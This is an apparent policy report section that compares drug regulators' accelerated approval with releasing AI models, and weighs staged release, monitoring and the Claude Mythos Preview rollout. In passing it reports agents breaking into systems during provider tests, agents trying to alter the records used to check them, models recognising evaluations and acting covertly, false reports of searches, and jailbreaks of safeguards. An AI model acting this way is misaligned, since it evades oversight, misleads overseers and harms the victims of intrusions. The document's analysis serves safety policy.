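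The best real evidence for resilience is that the malicious package Claude Mythos 5 had published was removed automatically, without help from Anthropic. Owners of the systems that had installed it could clean them. But software libraries have long dealt with malicious packages, and few institutions have comparable practice with a deliberately engineered disease. Even for ordinary AI incidents, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses as fragmented and sometimes improvised.

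Open weights complicate this reply, because defenders can use them too. Tse and colleagues argue that defenders who run a model on their own machines can respond faster and depend less on a few companies. Nobody can cut off these defenders' access overnight, as happened in June to the allied governments using Mythos. In software, where defenders can often repair a flaw within days of finding it, that independence may be worth the loss of control. That case is harder to make for biology, where a new vaccine takes months to develop and attackers would already have the published model.

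## What drug regulators learned from approving medicines before the evidence was complete

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let some medicines reach patients on incomplete evidence and required the company to supply the rest later. This route is called accelerated approval. The European Union introduced a similar one, conditional marketing authorisation, in 2006. Regulators accept that some patients will take a drug that turns out not to help, because others may die waiting for complete evidence. Their record shows how well later evidence replaces earlier evidence when the law requires it by a deadline.

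### How early approval works

A company normally has to show in trials that its drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer, which can take many years for a slow disease. Accelerated approval shortens the wait for drugs that treat a serious or life-threatening condition and offer a meaningful improvement over existing treatments. It lets the company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood test or a scan that doctors expect to predict a benefit. *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, in the U.S. Code, requires the surrogate to be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit".

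FDA's draft guide for companies, *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), sorts surrogates by how much is known about them. Lower blood pressure predicts fewer strokes so reliably that it can support an ordinary approval. A rise in haemoglobin is less certain to make people with sickle cell disease feel better, but it can support an accelerated approval. Many other measurements can support neither kind of approval. Even a plausible surrogate can mislead, as when drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats or raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, failed to protect patients' hearts as expected.

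FDA must set conditions for any confirmatory trial it requires by the day it grants accelerated approval. These conditions may include enrolment targets and a completion date. The trial usually measures the drug's benefit directly. The company reports on progress about every 180 days, and the drug's label must state what remains uncertain. If the trial verifies the benefit, FDA converts the approval to a regular one.

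FDA can withdraw the approval if the company unduly delays the confirmatory trial, the trial fails to verify the benefit, other evidence casts doubt on the drug's safety or effectiveness, or the company promotes the drug misleadingly. The agency must first give the company notice and reasons, offer it a meeting and a written appeal, and invite public comment. If the company asks, the agency must also consult an advisory committee, unless one has already advised on the matter. FDA advises against using accelerated approval when a confirmatory trial would not be feasible.

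Europe's conditional authorisation covers drugs for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases, rare diseases and public health emergencies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has to conclude that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks on the data so far, that the company can probably supply the missing data, that the drug meets an unmet need, and that the benefit of having it now outweighs the risk from the missing data. The European Commission then grants the authorisation for one year. The company must apply each year to renew it, and the Commission can suspend or revoke it in between. An American accelerated approval continues until somebody acts to end it.

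European reviewers also often decide without knowing whether a drug extends life. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* examined how EMA and NICE, which advises the English health service on what to pay for, reviewed cancer drugs with American accelerated approval. For 43 of 52 uses, the reviewers had no data showing longer survival.

### How often companies supplied the missing evidence

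Companies missed more than half of their deadlines for confirmatory trials. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, examined 100 trials completed or due by September 2021. Of these, 54 were late, although the FDA had typically allowed about three and a half years. Half of the late trials eventually met the requirement, typically a year late, but 24 were still unfinished. Of the 16 trials outside cancer, 15 were late.

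The inspector general of the US health department got a lower figure by counting only unfinished trials. Its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 35 of 104 drug applications with unfinished trials had at least one past its original completion date, and four had trials between five and nearly twelve years overdue. Over four years, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials. Even trials that are on time can be very slow. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* reports that FDA gave the maker of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, a nine-year deadline.

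Finished trials didn't always answer the original question. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a Harvard study of 46 cancer indications (specific uses of a drug) that FDA approved between 2013 and 2017. After at least five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit (longer life or better quality of life). FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, so at least nine of the 46 were converted without such proof. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period and reports a significant survival gain in the confirmatory trials of 34 of 102 converted indications.

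These figures probably understate how many of the drugs work. Some trials didn't measure survival, and in slow-growing cancers the treatments patients receive afterwards can hide a drug's effect. But nobody can tell which of the unproven drugs work, and the later trials were supposed to settle that.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimate that 178,708 people insured by Medicare received cancer drugs early, under accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. About 45% took a drug for an indication with a proven survival benefit, and 17% took one for an indication that later lost its approval. Together the patients gained about 76,000 years of life, 68% of them from three approvals for melanoma or lung cancer drugs. The benefit of early access therefore depends heavily on a few very good drugs, which a stricter rule would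 have delayed along with the rest.

Staff of the drug company Amgen take a more favourable view in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022). They call the programme largely successful because half of all accelerated approvals had converted to regular approval, in a median of 3.2 years. But conversion is a weak test of success, because FDA often grants it based on another surrogate endpoint.

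Withdrawing an indication that fails takes about as long as confirming one that succeeds. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31 of 167 cancer indications had lost their accelerated approval by August 2024, after a median of 3.83 years. AACR reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 for approvals between 2013 and 2017. Part of that fall comes from the study's end date, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to withdraw by then. But 24 of the 31 cancer withdrawals came in the last five years, so FDA and the companies seem to have become more willing to withdraw indications.

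### Makena and imatinib

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for women who were pregnant with one baby and had already had a spontaneous premature birth. FDA approved it in February 2011, relying mainly on one trial in which fewer of the treated women gave birth before 37 weeks. FDA considered that reduction reasonably likely to mean healthier babies. In the approval letter, it required a second trial, called PROLONG, in the same kind of patient.

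PROLONG had begun recruiting in 2009, but it was far from fully enrolled when Makena went on sale. After that, American women had little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and most participants came from other countries. The results arrived in March 2019 and showed that Makena had not reduced premature births or made the babies healthier.

FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which was held two years later (The Hospitalist). By then the company was Covis Pharma, which offered to promote the drug only for high-risk women, run a new trial in that group and study the effect on babies' health (JD Supra). The decision was harder because Makena was the only drug approved to prevent preterm birth. Covis eventually gave in to pressure from FDA (Fortune, 2023), and on 6 April 2023 the agency withdrew Makena and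 eight generic versions (FDA, 2023). Pregnant women had been able to get the drug for eight years before the trial failed and for four years afterwards.

Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, is the kind of drug that accelerated approval is meant for, and Naci and colleagues cite it as one whose early availability brought patients substantial gains. FDA approved it in May 2001 because leukaemia cells disappeared from many patients' blood, and in some the abnormal chromosome behind the disease became undetectable. By then, a trial comparing it with interferon, the older treatment, had recruited all 1,106 of its newly diagnosed patients. The trial's results appeared in 2003, and by the end of that year FDA had converted the first approval from accelerated to regular. About 83% of patients who started on imatinib in the trial were still alive ten years later. Most of the interferon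 group switched to imatinib, which made the survival comparison unreliable, but the effect was large enough that this hardly mattered.

### The reform of 2022 and the changes since

In December 2022 Congress allowed FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. The same law required the agency to set the trial's conditions by the date of approval, introduced the six-monthly progress reports and changed the procedure for withdrawal. Companies can now have a meeting and appeal in writing, whereas Makena's manufacturer had obtained a public hearing under the old procedure.

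The case for starting the trial early rests mostly on comparisons like these, from the two studies by Tibau and colleagues:

| Cancer indications | Trial under way at approval | Trial not under way |
|---|---|---|
| Median years to regular approval | 2.78 | 5.59 |
| Median years to withdrawal | 3.81 | 7.31 |

Companies with strong drugs may start their trials sooner, so an order to start early might save less time than it appears to in the table. The withdrawal figures also come from only 31 cases. Still, starting early should save some time, because patients are easier to recruit before they can get the drug from their own doctor.

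Makena's trial was already under way, so requiring a trial to have started would not have been enough in its case. Under another FDA draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the company also needs a reasonable completion date, enough progress to make that date believable, and patients already enrolled. If the agency expects recruitment to become much harder once the drug is on sale, it may require the trial to be fully enrolled before approval. It may waive the requirement that a trial be under way for some rare diseases, or when the trial has to wait for an outbreak.

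It is too early to say how much the reform has helped. In a January 2025 report, quoted by Pharmacy Times (2025), the inspector general still described the confirmatory trial as a guardrail "limited in execution". Meanwhile, FDA has become more flexible about what it accepts before approval:

- In September 2025 it introduced principles for treatments of very rare genetic diseases, which tell companies what kinds of evidence can show that a drug works.
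- In 2026 it began accepting a single well-designed trial for any product, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, and drafted guidance on individualised treatments for diseases too rare for randomised trials.
- On 14 October 2026 it announced plans to "reimagine" how it regulates drugs for rare diseases, as reported by Jensen (2026), in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*.

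Surrogates are also widely used outside accelerated approval. Over two decades, most approvals of cancer drugs for adults were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on surrogate evidence, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. A regular approval doesn't automatically require a confirmatory trial, so FDA accepted this weaker evidence with no guarantee that better evidence would follow.

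### What regulators don't postpone

Accelerated approval relaxes the requirements for showing that a drug works much more than those for showing that it is safe. The legal standard for safety is the same as for any other drug. According to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*, FDA staff who reviewed 25 years of cancer approvals found that companies had collected, on average, safety data on about twice as many patients as efficacy data.

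Some harms are discovered late because the trials are small and short. Among the converted cancer drugs, the median trial behind the first approval had 143 patients. If none of 143 patients suffers a particular side effect, the rule of three puts its true rate below about 2%, and safety data on twice as many people would lower that limit to about 1%. Even at that lower limit, if 10,000 people took the drug, up to 100 could suffer a side effect that nobody had seen in the trials. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found no withdrawals for safety among 57 non-cancer indications, but the FDA often added a boxed warning, its strongest kind, after approval.

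Accelerated approval mainly postpones evidence of a drug's benefits, but for AI models the harms are usually the uncertain part. Customers can judge for themselves whether a coding assistant or chatbot is useful. A provider that releases a model and studies its dangers afterwards is therefore postponing safety evidence, which drug regulators postpone least. Accelerated approval is a poor precedent for that, and no precedent at all for releasing a model that might help somebody start an epidemic. It also depends on patients being seriously ill and having few alternatives, whereas people who wait six months for a better chatbot can use the old one.

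### How far AI models meet the same conditions

Later evidence could replace earlier evidence for imatinib because the company had made a defined claim, a study with a timetable would test that claim, the pill stayed the same, doctors knew who was taking it, and the FDA had the power to withdraw the drug. A general-purpose model does not fully meet any of these five conditions, though some look easier to meet than others.

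Drug approval covers a particular use in a particular group of patients, so one trial can refute the claim behind it. People use ChatGPT for help with homework, contracts and grief, and no trial could test a claim that it is safe for everything. A regulator could still require a narrow claim about one harm, such as that a new personality makes users no lonelier than the old one did. AI with a narrow purpose already fits this kind of approval, and by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024).

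A surrogate measure needs to be chosen as carefully as the claim it supports. Most tests that AI providers run before release are in effect surrogates, and few have a proven link to injuries. OpenAI collected good ratings before its April 2025 update, but they were a poor guide to whether the model's flattery would hurt users. Models beat most experts on written virology questions, yet the largest laboratory trial found no clear advantage for novices who used them. A drug company with similar evidence would have trouble persuading FDA that its surrogate was reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit.

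Studies with deadlines are the easiest condition to meet. The trials on loneliness took two to four weeks, a small fraction of the time a cancer trial needs. A provider could recruit users and set aside a comparison group before launch, then report a month or two later. Makena shows the risk of leaving recruitment until after launch. Once everyone has the product, a comparison group is expensive to create, as Zhao and colleagues found when they paid people to give up AI assistants. For effects that take years to appear, such as lost skills or changes in how children make friends, a confirmatory study would take closer to as long as a medical trial.

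An AI product would probably be gone before such a study was finished. If a regulator had given OpenAI the three and a half years that drug companies typically get, a study of GPT-4o would have been due in November 2027, but OpenAI kept updating the model and removed it from ChatGPT after 21 months. A regulator could forbid changes while a study runs, but that would also delay fixes. It would be more practical to study a behaviour that persists between versions, such as flattery, and to require a short new test whenever an update changes it. The evidence would then apply to the next version only as far as the two behave alike, and nobody has to assume that similarity with a drug.

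Drug regulators can identify patients from prescriptions. Naci and colleagues used insurance records to estimate how many people had taken each drug, although they had to infer from diagnoses and other medicines what it was for. Chatbots are used without a prescription, so the provider can identify an account but usually doesn't know the user's age, illnesses or reason for asking, and no doctor follows up with the user to stop the use if necessary. However, the provider's logs can show every exchange, whereas a drug company rarely knows whether a patient took the pill. The developer of an open-weight model has neither a list of users nor a log.

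A regulator also has to be able to end a product's sale on the basis of evidence. The US government's June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos showed that it could force a frontier model off the market in 90 minutes. But it acted through export controls, and 90 minutes leaves no time for the notice, appeal and public comment that drug law requires. The FDA followed a full procedure for Makena and took four years after the failed trial to end its sale. Neither is a good model for a harm that spreads as fast as a software update, and no order can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

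The drug record also suggests that regulators should use their power before they grant full approval. Edward Cliff, who presented the Harvard study, warned that FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one, because it then becomes harder to get trials finished or drugs withdrawn. AI regulators would likewise have the most influence before release. Annual renewal, which Europe requires for conditionally approved drugs, would preserve some of that influence afterwards, because the provider would have to deliver the promised study to stay on the market and the regulator wouldn't have to prove harm first.

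*Certified Safe* argues for serious consideration of approval regulation, the system used for drugs, for frontier AI, and recommends groundwork to complete before a regulator applies it to any model. It cites *An FDA for AI?*, in which Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. They argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, its harms are deeply uncertain and can spread from one person to another, and responsibility is divided among the many companies that build, host and adapt a model. They expect better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to remove some of these obstacles in time.

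## Deciding what must be shown before release and what can be learned after

Drug regulators decide for each drug which evidence can wait until after approval. For AI models, that decision has to be made separately for each harm, because the same model can have one fault that its provider fixes in a day and another that causes irreparable damage.

### From a description to a choice

The harm needs to be described concretely enough for two people to agree on whether it has happened. "Chatbots damage mental health" is too vague. "A man tells a chatbot for weeks that he has a secret mission, the chatbot agrees, and he stops taking his medication" describes the behaviour and the injury, and suggests that relatives or doctors might notice.

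With that description, someone can estimate how visible, attributable and reversible the harm is, and whether detecting it would take days, months or years. If a single case would be irreversible and unacceptable, the evidence is needed before release, because real use would provide it only through the disaster itself. For any other harm, they can look for the weakest of the five steps from noticing the harm to checking the fix.

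Monitoring after release is enough when people notice the harm within days, the provider can trace and remove the fault, and the injuries heal. It is no longer enough if an audit finds that only a small share of those affected report the harm.

If a harm builds slowly and only a comparison between groups would reveal it, the provider can release the model and commit to finishing a study by a set date. As with accelerated approval of medicines, the provider should recruit the comparison group before launch and face a penalty if it misses the deadline. Early signs of severe injury would be a reason to withdraw the feature before the study ends.

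Staged release means giving the model to a small, chosen group and widening access as evidence comes in. It suits harms that are serious but containable, or whose form nobody can predict. It can't work for a model with published weights, since one early user can share the weights with everyone.

Strong evidence of safety is needed before release for harms where even one event would be unacceptable, or where a serious injury would leave no sign that the model contributed. The standard is strong evidence because no test can show that a risk is zero. A provider could relax this requirement if a trial of the current model found that it adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do.

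The rule of three shows how large a first stage has to be. Suppose a provider wants to know that a serious injury affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 users. It needs 30,000 users without a case. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, about three of those users will suffer the injury, compared with 1,000 if the provider had released to 10 million users at once. The expected number of injuries stays at three whatever rate the provider wants to rule out, because a lower rate needs a proportionally larger stage. But if only 5% of injured people report it, the stage has to be 20 times as large and about 60 people will suffer the injury. Staged release is therefore reasonable when a handful of injuries is tolerable and people report them.

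| Harm | Weakest step | Choice | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering behaviour | Checking the fix | Release with monitoring, after a flattery test | Stage it if there is no sound earlier version to restore |
| Delusions | Reporting, because the user believes the chatbot | Release with a dated study | Hold it back if the provider can't search conversations |
| Emotional dependence | Noticing, because nothing happens on a particular day | Release with a dated study | Stage it if the product is for children |
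| False work reports | Noticing, because few users read the log | Release with monitoring and an automatic check of each report | Stage it if the assistant can change live systems that have no backup |
| Agent break-ins | Noticing, because nobody searches the logs | Staged release, starting with the provider's own tests | Rely on monitoring once drills show that staff stop nearly every break-in |
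| Routine misuse | Noticing, because offenders hide | Release with monitoring | Stage it if the model gives attackers much more than existing tools do |
| Hidden uplift | Tracing, because nothing shows that AI helped | Proof first for grave crimes, from uplift trials | Release it if a trial of the current model finds almost no uplift |
| Irreversible catastrophe | Every step comes too late | Proof first | Stage it if strong evidence puts the risk below an agreed limit |

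These choices apply to models the provider runs itself. A provider that publishes the weights has to learn nearly everything it needs to know before release.

### Delusions

Delusions are hard to assign to either group. Some cases have ended in death, which seems to call for proof of safety before release, but no test could prove that a chatbot will never worsen anyone's psychosis. The chatbot people already use carries the same risk, so it is more useful to ask whether a new version is worse than the one it replaces.

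The provider can answer part of that before release. Østergaard's role-play with ChatGPT showed how easy such a test can be to run. Testers could run several hundred long, scripted conversations in which a user's beliefs grow steadily stranger, and the provider could refuse to launch a version that agrees more often than the current one. Real users don't follow scripts, though, and some fall ill only after weeks of use.

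A study can avoid relying on reports, the weakest step, by comparing conversations. The provider would keep a random group on the old version for three months, then compare how often signs of psychosis or mania appear in each group. If such signs appear in 0.07% of users, as OpenAI estimated, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 91,000 people per group to detect a 50% rise and about 2.3 million to detect a 10% rise. A service with 800 million weekly users has enough people for either. If half of the flagged users are false alarms, a 50% rise in real cases looks like a 25% rise in flagged users, and the study needs four times as many people.

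Some people could still become ill during those three months, so the provider should also give relatives a way to report, which they lacked in 2025. A provider that keeps no conversations can't run this study, so it should probably hold back the features most likely to feed delusions, such as a very warm manner combined with memory of earlier chats, until someone has tested them in a supervised trial.

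### Agent break-ins

A provider's log usually contains every command an agent uses in a break-in, but someone has to read the log and be able to stop the agent. In 2026, OpenAI's tests continued despite early warnings, and Anthropic's records went unread for months. Tracing a break-in is quick once someone looks. The harm is only partly reversible, because a victim can close the security hole but can't get copied data back.

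Most of the known cases happened during providers' own tests, so the stages should start there and gradually expand what the agent can reach. The agent would begin on sealed machines, and someone who did not build them would confirm that they are offline, unlike the ones in Anthropic's tests. The agent would then work for staff with limited permissions, and only later for customers.

A provider could use drills to decide when to move to the next stage. It would stage imitation break-ins without warning the staff on call, then record how many the monitors flag and how long a person takes to stop the agent. If the monitors catch all of 60 imitations, the rule of three puts their miss rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence. They could miss a larger share of real break-ins, which may be harder to recognise. An agent that can alter the records people use to check it, as some of OpenAI's agents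 tried to do, shouldn't have internet access until the provider has fixed that.

### What tests before release can miss

Staged release and requiring proof of safety before release both rely on tests, which may not cover the fault that matters, as OpenAI's tests didn't cover flattery in April 2025. Models can also often tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Given one of each, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older models. The researchers asked the models directly, so the result shows that models can make this distinction, but not that they do so unprompted.

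Standard tests are especially easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify OpenAI's own transcripts. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seems to have recognised the tests by obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

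Researchers disagree about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which models acted covertly more often after researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the other hazardous ones. However, more obviously dangerous tasks may have prompted both the suspicion and the caution, and the researchers found that suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study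 of open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had small effects at most.

Models may unavoidably suspect that some tests are tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that people probably don't yet give models many of the riskiest tasks, so the task itself looks like a test. If a model later meets the same task in real use, it will have the same reason for suspicion, so the test may still predict what it does.

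Tests can also be made more realistic. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer, had the new model write its own, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When a kind of misbehaviour later became at least 1.5 times more or less common, these replays had predicted the direction in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses. To test an unreleased agent without risking damage to live systems, the researchers had another model imitate the tools. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

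However, the replays can miss failures or badly underestimate them. For GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search, but the real rate was 35.2. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has a 90% chance of missing it. The graders also judge only one new answer per conversation, so they could easily overlook a chatbot that agrees slightly more each week with a user's delusion.

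Weak tests do not make monitoring adequate. Suppose tests catch half of all dangerous faults and monitoring stops one in ten of the rest in time, so that together they stop 55%. If the tests catch only a fifth and monitoring still stops one in ten of the rest, the total falls to 28%. The same weakness can also affect both tests and monitoring, since Claude's repeated claim to be in a simulation would also have misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Poor tests are a reason to use smaller release stages and better trials. Only the trials help with hidden uplift, which monitoring can't detect.

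### The staged release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far of a staged release. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic would need better safeguards before making models this capable generally available, and it planned to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous Claude Opus model.

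The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on standard hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious in open-source software, and judged 91% of them real and 62% both real and serious. Repairs were much slower. Developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the numbers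 odd and criticised the company for withholding the details. Even on Anthropic's account, a head start helps only as far as defenders can make repairs, and no test of the model could have measured their capacity to do so.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). The review combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a known flaw, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. It was unclear how much the model helped find flaws in practice. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use, so they may just have searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking code, the model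 found one minor flaw. Anthropic could have learned more if some partners had spent the same amount on an older model.

On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access and said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the safeguards needed for general release did not yet exist. Seven days later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

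Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch. Outsiders competing for rewards had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic disclosed that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Ziosi and colleagues write that in established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. The April announcement gave no measure of how strong the safeguards had to be, so outsiders couldn't judge whether Anthropic had met its condition or relaxed it.

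Nine weeks of restricted use produced good evidence of what the model could do but little about how a public version would withstand hostile users, because trusted partners had no reason to attack the safeguards. Amazon's researchers found a way to bypass the safeguards only after the public launch.

Monitoring also made outside testing harder. Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, some independent testers then withheld their confidential test questions, and Fable's safeguards blocked other questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

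After the government's June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale would measure how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack and how easily others can obtain it. If providers agreed on such a scale before launch, they could state in advance which findings would stop the next stage of release. Staged release has continued since the public launch. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, with weaker blocking for those who qualify.

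### Where the main positions part

Anthropic defends gradual release by arguing that no provider can currently make a model immune to misuse. In its June statement, the company says it aims to make bypasses narrow or expensive and to detect and stop the attacks that get through. It also sees a downside to waiting, because it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Anthropic still thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

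Advocates of approval would put the burden of proof on the developer. *Certified Safe* asks governments to consider a system in which a company would need a regulator's permission before release. If nobody could show that a model was safe enough, its release would have to wait. These advocates therefore see the weakness of current tests as a reason for delay, whereas supporters of gradual release see it as a reason to learn from limited use.

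Others put more trust in resilience and ordinary regulation. Tse and colleagues would judge an open release partly by how much damage society could absorb. Some sceptics of Anthropic's warnings argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. However, Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos. Stein and colleagues suggest collecting reports of AI incidents from existing sector regulators and creating an ombudsman to whom citizens could report harm. They note that accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. Ordinary regulation may therefore work only where institutions are already strong.

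Better tests would narrow the disagreement. If tests reliably predicted harm, regulators could approve models quickly and would have less to learn from a gradual release. With today's tests, a strict regulator might refuse almost everything, and a lenient one would approve models on weak evidence. Anthropic similarly complained that the June order's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if governments applied it to everyone.

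The positions also depend on how fast and honest monitoring is. Anthropic stopped one extortion campaign within about a month, but took several months to find break-ins by its own agents. Providers hold the logs and choose what to publish. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and that commercial interests could conflict with public safety when governments promised companies full confidentiality. Outside access to logs and the results of drills would give all three camps better evidence.

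The damage done by delaying a release depends so much on which harm the delay is meant to prevent that a single rule for a whole model works badly. If a provider holds back a warmer personality for three months, people can use the old one. Keeping Mythos Preview from the organisations that maintain critical software would have left them less time to find flaws before attackers had a similar model. Keeping it from the public for nine weeks gave those organisations time to make repairs, and the 455 serious flaws still without a known patch in late May suggest that more time would have helped. In biology, delay can hold up research into treatments, but a provider can reduce this problem by giving access only to selected researchers. At Fable's launch, Anthropic planned to give a small number of vetted biologists a version without the biology filter and keep the filter on for everyone else.
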